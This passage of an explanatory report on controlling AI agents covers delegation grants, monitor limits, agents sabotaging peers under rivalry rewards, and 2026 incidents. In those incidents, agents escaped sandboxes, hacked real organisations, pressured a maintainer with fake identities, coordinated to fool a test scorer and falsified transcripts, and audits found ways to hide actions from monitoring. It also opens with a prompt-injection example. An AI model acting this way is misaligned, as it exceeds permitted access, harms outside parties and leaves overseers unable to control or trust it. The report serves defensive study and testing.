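- purpose(child) ⪯ purpose(parent), meaning that the child's purpose is the same or a part of the parent's
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent has a worker format the summary. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send parts of the contract to an outside website. The worker's grant covers only transforming text and returning it to the user, so DelegateGuard blocks the upload. If the worker tries to create a grant that includes the website, DelegateGuard blocks that too.

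When the user revokes a grant, DelegateGuard also cancels every grant derived from it, and it checks the chain again before each action. Suppose the user withdraws the email assistant's access while a sub-agent still has an email in its queue. When the sub-agent tries to send the email, DelegateGuard refuses because the assistant's grant is no longer valid. If the sub-agent held an independent copy of the user's access token, the email would still go out.

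### What the grants stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard in 90 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Half of the runs contained an attack. Without protection, the agents would have leaked data in 38 of those 45 runs (84.4%). DelegateGuard reduced this to nine (20%), and the agents still completed all 45 harmless tasks.

In separate scripted tests, a plain list of permitted destinations reduced leaks as much as DelegateGuard did. The grants helped with problems that such a list can't detect. In five cases, an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in another five, it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard blocked them.

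The result depends on the first grant, which a trusted program derives from the user's task. When the researchers added one outside website to that grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Each later grant could be narrowed correctly and still include the website. When they left permission to send data out of the first grant, DelegateGuard blocked all the legitimate tasks.

All nine leaks in the main test came from a task in which the agent reviewed code and posted a comment that outsiders could read. The agent was allowed to post there, and DelegateGuard doesn't check the comment's content. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system whose decisions depend on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not on the content or amount of data. If such a system permits a harmless message, it must also permit one containing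 a secret if those inputs are the same, because it can't tell them apart. Anyone who can read the destination can then read the secret.

The proof applies to the email assistant. A sub-agent that may answer the plumber's questions about an invoice can also add the user's medical history to the reply under the same label. In the researchers' tests, a monitor that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five harmless messages.

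### Rules that no single run can break

Some limits concern how an agent would behave in different circumstances. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share when the user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free at 10 and 11, and the assistant offers 10 if she has an ordinary meeting at another hour but 11 if she has a confidential job interview then. Each offer looks harmless, but the choice between them reveals something about why she is busy.

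The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs, t and t′:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the request and other non-sensitive information, and hi is the sensitive information the agent can read. D picks out the part of hi that the agent may use, in this case the free slots. The agent's output is obs, and α keeps the part of it that matters for the rule. If two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must offer the same time in both.

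A single run can't break this rule, since any run gives the same output as itself. A monitor that sees only one run and never raises a false alarm must therefore allow every run, so it detects no violations. The proof holds however the monitor decides, even if it uses a perfect language model. It is a special case of Schneider's result that a monitor cannot enforce information-flow rules exactly.

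Gates are still useful against combinations of actions. Pandey and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of failure, and their impossibility proof covers only one. A monitor with enough information about the current run can catch the other seven, though one of them only with some false alarms. The proof doesn't cover an agent that reads a bank statement and then emails it, because the whole violation happens in one run.

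When nine language models judged the scheduling assistant's steps one at a time, eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, about as often as it did in harmless trials. When the models could compare both runs, eight found the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick found it in 17.

Before deploying a scheduling assistant, a company could change only the reason for a busy hour and check whether the assistant's offers change. Agents' answers often vary at random, so the company would need many runs and could never be certain. It's simpler to give the assistant a calendar without the reasons, so that its offers can't depend on them. But then the assistant also can't use the reasons for legitimate purposes, such as moving a less important meeting.

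### Agents that interfere with each other

Agents on a shared system may also be able to change each other's work. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, points out that companies usually assign permissions by role but assign work by task. An agent that manages software releases may be able to cancel any release, although it is responsible for only one. Kanchi studied when agents act on another agent's work even though no attacker or prompt injection is involved.

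In the main experiment, two agents each prepared a release on shared computers. In some runs, each agent's reward depended only on its own score, and in others on the difference between the two scores:

reward = 50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2

An agent with a score of 0 would receive nothing if the other scored 100, but 50 if it made the other fail. The agents could always cancel each other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the list of suggested actions included that option, and whether the prompt explained its effect. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered when the list included the option:

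| Reward | Effect explained? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference between scores | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Difference between scores | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent interfered when the list left the option out, although the agents still had the necessary tool. Some of GLM-5's zeros are less informative because the model often returned no text. The agent that started behind never finished its own release, so the experiment doesn't show that agents gave up a realistic chance of success to interfere.

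Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of their 100 combined runs. They usually explained that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and mentioned how the work was assigned in only about 28% of their explanations. Not interfering is better behaviour, but the company can't assume that the next model will refuse too, or that a model will respect an assignment when it sees no harm in ignoring it.

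Kanchi then separately tested two controls on agents that handled security incidents. The first was code that refused any action on another agent's incident, and the second was a judge model that decided whether to refuse an action. Both stopped all the interference. Without them, interference made the other agent miss a deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With either control, the other agent missed a deadline in at most one run.

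The remaining case came from an action that both controls allowed. The shared system prioritized the most severe incident, so an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own and delay the other. Similarly, if two payment agents share a daily cap and one marks all its bills as urgent, it can use up the cap before the other pays anything, without touching the other's work. To catch this, the company would have to check the due dates against the invoices.

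### What access tokens and protocols provide

Companies already use standards for delegation between programs. OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing her password. The program instead receives a token that specifies what it may do. An extension called Token Exchange lets a program trade its token for a new one that it can use to access another service on the user's behalf.

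The new token can record who delegated to whom. If the assistant asks a payment agent to pay the plumber, the token can name the user, the payment agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. The IETF draft *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) explains that a token can hold a chain of several agents this way. Another field can restrict which agents may act for the user.

A record of the chain doesn't limit what the agents in it can do. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the names of earlier actors are only informational, and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and check the chain. Their draft proposes six ways to do this, but it isn't yet a standard. Muruaga notes that Token Exchange also doesn't specify how permissions should shrink at each step, and that it neither prohibits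 combinations of actions nor takes account of what an agent has already done. A token that allows both reading statements and sending email therefore allows an agent to do one after the other.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on OAuth. The July 2026 version of its *Authorization* rules requires a server that supports authorisation to accept only tokens issued for that server. A token for the mail server therefore doesn't work at the bank, and the mail server can't pass it on to another service. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without any authentication.

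MCP also lets an agent's permissions grow during a task. If an agent has permission to read files and tries to change one, the server can refuse and name the permission required. The agent's software can then request a new token that covers the old permissions and the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this suits long tasks, where an agent may need more access as it learns more. An agent can start with very little access, which follows the principle of least privilege, but may end up with much more than its current step requires. A separate component, such as a gateway between the agents and the servers, would have to enforce APC's rule that permissions only shrink.

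### The cost of a shared record

A company can enforce some limits without a shared record. Some tokens, such as macaroons, let any holder add restrictions but not remove them, so each agent can narrow a permission before passing it on. The service that receives the token can check the restrictions itself. Limits on totals and forbidden combinations of actions do need a shared record, because no agent's token shows what the other agents have done since that token was issued. Revocation also needs a shared list, unless the company is willing to wait for tokens to expire.

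The record is a single point of failure. APC refuses every action when it can't write to its log, so one fault can stop the whole team. The company can keep copies of the record on several machines, but the machines have to agree on the current total before each payment. Otherwise, two of them could each approve spending the same last 250 euros.

In Muruaga's tests on an idle laptop, APC made 99% of its decisions within 0.24 milliseconds, excluding the time for network communication and storing the log. But APC has to decide on actions one at a time, so agents may have to queue. If each decision took 10 milliseconds in practice and 1,200 agents proposed an action at the same moment, the last one would wait 12 seconds for a decision. The company can shorten the queue by separating records that don't affect each other. For example, payments to the plumber and the gardener count towards different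 caps, so neither has to wait for the other.

Deciding how long the record should last is harder. APC starts a new one for each session, so an agent can read a secret in one session and send it in the next, as Muruaga acknowledges. If the record never expired, an assistant that had once read a statement could never send another email under the same rule. A company could keep a record of sensitive files longer and forget routine ones, but it would have to classify the files correctly.

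The record also covers only what passes through it. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated, and a gate that checked each agent's session separately would not have detected what they did together.

Other organisations may not want to share a record. Suppose the email assistant sends receipts to an accountant whose agent prepares the tax return. The user's company can't see what that agent does with them, and the accountant can't reveal its full record without exposing other clients. Prasad and colleagues propose some formats that disclose only part of a delegation chain, but the two firms would still have to trust each other's software to report it correctly. Unless the firms agree to this, the company should treat the receipts as released once they leave its system and decide beforehand whether the accountant may have them.

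The company can enforce the daily cap without a shared record by letting each of the two payment agents pay the plumber at most 250 euros a day. Together, the agents could then never pay more than 500 euros a day, even if their separate gates lost contact with each other. But both gates would block a 300-euro bill, even if the plumber had received nothing that day.

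## Whether the enforcement layer covers everything in real deployments

A gate that refuses the plumber's second payment has no effect on a payment that reaches the bank another way. Anderson required a reference monitor that the system always invokes, that the controlled program can't alter, and that people can verify. In 2026, several organisations reported that their agents had broken into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people. These reports are the best public evidence of how well working systems meet Anderson's requirements. Most of the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary company's agent would do the same.

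In some of these incidents, the agent already had a working connection to the outside system and didn't break through any barrier, although nobody had authorised what it did there. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents were supposed to be isolated, but the isolation failed.

### Access without authority

An agent's access often lets it do more than it is authorized to do. For example, the email assistant may be allowed to pay only approved suppliers but hold a bank login that can pay anyone.

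The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this problem in its own tests in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models with open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

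Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining models took none in 44 runs. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. No software restricted whom they could contact either, so even a perfect reference monitor would have had no rule to apply.

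*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment had misunderstood each other.

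The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped its attack once it decided that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases. Still, no barrier was in place, so the outcome depended on each model's judgement.

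Google has had incidents too. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* reports that its Gemini model hacked three companies in cybersecurity experiments.

### When isolation failed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tested its agents in sandboxes without internet access and meant most of them to work alone. The sandboxes relied on a shared internal service to install software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about. Isolation failed at that service, and the agents reached one another and the internet.

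METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

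Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. A company that gives an agent a task it can't complete within its permissions may see similar behaviour on a smaller scale. If the email assistant has to pay a 600-euro bill today under a 500-euro cap, it has a reason to look for another way to pay.

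OpenAI's system met none of Anderson's three requirements. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning and actions, but it did not run them on these tests. The agents also gained administrator control of a group of computers that supported the sandboxes, so they could have altered the barrier. METR found that agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

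OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the shared service contained flaws those tests hadn't found. This supports Anderson's doubts about break-in tests. The sandbox's security depended on the shared service, so the service was in effect part of the barrier.

Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats a misconfigured test and an escape through an unknown flaw as different kinds of failure. They also need different remedies. Somebody could have found Anthropic's open connection in a minute by trying to load a web page from the test machine. Finding an unknown flaw in large software can take experts months, so OpenAI needed a second barrier that would still work when the first failed.

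### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The organisations took between three days and several months to discover what their agents had done:

| Incident | Began | Operator discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
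| A fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | About 7 months |

AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic after the agent had contacted real people. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was leaving messages and that agents had reached the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. The leaders who handled that incident didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI says it rebuilt the service.

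Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July review missed a fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff later came across while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

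### What the organisations changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks and monitors that can block an action during a run. It will also check that each task has a solution within the rules.

OpenAI is moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and has built network controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from providing a route to the internet. Its monitors must now cover all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by its more capable Astra-class models. OpenAI has also begun to reward models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

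Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave that environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

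Anthropic also asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to follow new practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. A false claim of this kind contributed to the July incidents by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

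In October, Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also stopped some public evaluations and moved others offline. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic did this because a wider review had found milder incidents outside the hacking tests. Claude models had run commands on a university's server, submitted forms on live websites against instructions, and got around limits in their own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

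Anthropic also tested new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour on the reported cases, and the tools blocked all of them. Effective tools would need to pass this test, but passing it is weak evidence that they would block other cases, because the company already knew what the tools had to catch.

### METR's audit of OpenAI's monitoring

Requiring a monitor doesn't ensure that every action reaches it. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how it monitors the agents its own staff use. They estimated that 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI had earlier said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its coverage, IT Brief UK reported. The two figures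 may refer to different systems and dates, but the gap is a good reason to have outsiders measure coverage.

The researchers also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. Another weakness could have let Codex agents bypass their restrictions and do anything the user running them could do. All of these violate Anderson's requirement that the controlled program can't alter the check.

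The estimate of 75% to 94% is the share of traffic that is eligible, meaning the monitor could examine it, but the monitor can still miss forbidden actions that it examines. If forbidden actions are spread evenly across all traffic and the monitor misses 10% of those it examines, it catches about 85% of them at the upper estimate (0.94 × 0.9) and about 68% at the lower one (0.75 × 0.9). An agent trying to avoid the monitor wouldn't spread its actions evenly, so the share caught could be much lower.

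The estimate also doesn't show what happened in the remaining 6% to 25%, which may have been entirely harmless. It covers OpenAI's internal agents but not those its customers run. And a monitor may raise an alert without stopping the action.

The findings are also out of date. They describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information.

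### Whether containment or detection comes first

Some security specialists think stronger containment is the main lesson of 2026. The SC Media commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* argues that software outside the model should authorise each action, and that every agent should have limited credentials and restricted network access. It also argues that containment must cover every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. The author's research team studied seven cases in which coding agents escaped their sandboxes because trusted software outside accepted something the agent had produced.

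Anthropic's first account of its incidents gives this side some support. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because the models had been misled about their environment. But a month later, it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence to suit themselves and for being willing to do harm to finish a task. A closed connection would have prevented the incidents under either explanation.

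Verma (2026) disagrees with this emphasis in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. She argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do, and that detection has to come first because people can't contain or control what they can't see.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for Verma's argument. OpenAI believed its sandbox worked, so it had no reason to strengthen it until somebody recognised that agents were getting out. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. But even a less accurate monitor might have helped, given how long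 the activity lasted and how many messages the agents exchanged.

But detection alone wasn't enough. An OpenAI team saw early signs in May, and the attack still happened because the information didn't lead to a decision to stop. Detection also comes too late for actions that take seconds and can't be undone, such as a bank transfer.

Most of the disagreement is about which failures to expect. Containment is cheaper and more reliable than a monitor when an agent gets out through a connection that somebody forgot to close, as in Anthropic's tests. But only detection can reveal that an agent has got out through a flaw nobody knows about. The email assistant's company can close the routes it knows about and look for others by comparing the bank statement with the gate's log.

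### Incidents without a denominator

Incident reports give the number of times a control failed but rarely the number of times it worked. Suppose agents at one company attempt 1,000 forbidden actions and its gate blocks 990, while agents at another attempt ten and nothing blocks them. Both companies report ten incidents, although the first company's gate stopped 99% of the attempts.

The 2026 reports include some totals, but these count test runs rather than attempts. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The second rate is roughly 2,000 times lower, but the figures don't show which organisation had better controls. AISI's agents all had internet access and the same kind of difficult task, whereas Anthropic searched a large set of runs in which it believed access might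 have been possible. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got in.

The number of incidents an organisation finds also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's count rose from three to four after it found the overlooked transcripts, and rose again when the company included less serious cases. The organisations Anthropic contacted about the July incidents hadn't noticed anything. Homeland Security News Wire cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, far more than they have described publicly. A company may have reported no incidents because its controls are excellent or because it hasn't searched for any.

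Even the detailed investigations have gaps. METR relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its data also omitted a small part of the activity it was investigating. AISI still can't establish when its agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

More useful figures for a company deploying an agent would be how many forbidden actions the agent proposed, how many the gate blocked, and how many took effect by another route. The gate's log provides the first two for calls that passed through it. The company has to estimate the third from records the agent doesn't control, such as bank statements and the mail server's list of sent messages.

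### Testing every route

A company can check its coverage without waiting for an incident by starting with the effect it wants to prevent and listing every way the agent could cause it. Starting from the list of tools would miss routes that nobody thinks of as tools. For instance, the email assistant could cause a payment by saving an invoice in a folder from which the accounting program pays automatically, or by emailing a colleague to ask him to pay.

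Staff should then attempt a forbidden action by each route, using a test account and the agent's own credentials. They should submit the action directly instead of asking the model to do it. If the model refuses, the test shows only that the model behaved well on that occasion, and the gate remains untested. For the assistant's payments, the tests could include:

| Route or target | Forbidden test action | Correct result |
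|---|---|---|
| Transfer tool | Pay a supplier 501 euros | The gate refuses and the bank records no payment |
| Web browser | Open the bank's login page | The network refuses the connection |
| Python tool | Contact the bank without the credential proxy | The network refuses the connection |
| Accounting program | Save an unapproved invoice in the payment folder | The system denies write access |
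| Second payment agent | Pay a supplier 300 euros after the assistant has paid him 300 | The gate refuses because the total would be 600 |
| Policy file | Change the cap from 500 to 5,000 euros | The system denies write access |
| Log | Delete the latest entry | The system denies write access |

Each test also needs a permitted action for comparison, such as a payment of 50 euros through the transfer tool. Otherwise, staff could mistake a broken network connection for a gate that works perfectly. They should check the result at the bank as well as in the harness, because money may have moved despite a refusal message.

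Testing the policy file and the log matters as much as testing the payment routes. An agent that can edit the cap doesn't need to bypass the gate, and one that can edit the log can hide what it did. The company should therefore keep the policy file, the log, the stored payment totals, and any setting that switches off monitoring under an account that the agent can't use.

SC Media's commentary also recommends testing what happens when a task is blocked, a tool fails or the agent reads untrusted text meant to redirect it. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI agent that received an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before it complied. OpenAI found that its own prompt had encouraged this, and changing the prompt reduced such behaviour but didn't eliminate it. After the direct tests, the company using the assistant could give it a 600-euro bill in the test system, watch what it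 does when the gate blocks the payment, and add any new route it finds to the list.

The assistant needs only one open route to make a forbidden payment, so the system has to pass all seven tests. The results apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test. If someone gives the assistant a company card the following week, it has a new way to pay that the gate doesn't check. The finance manager could require staff to repeat the tests before any new tool, credential or connection goes live.
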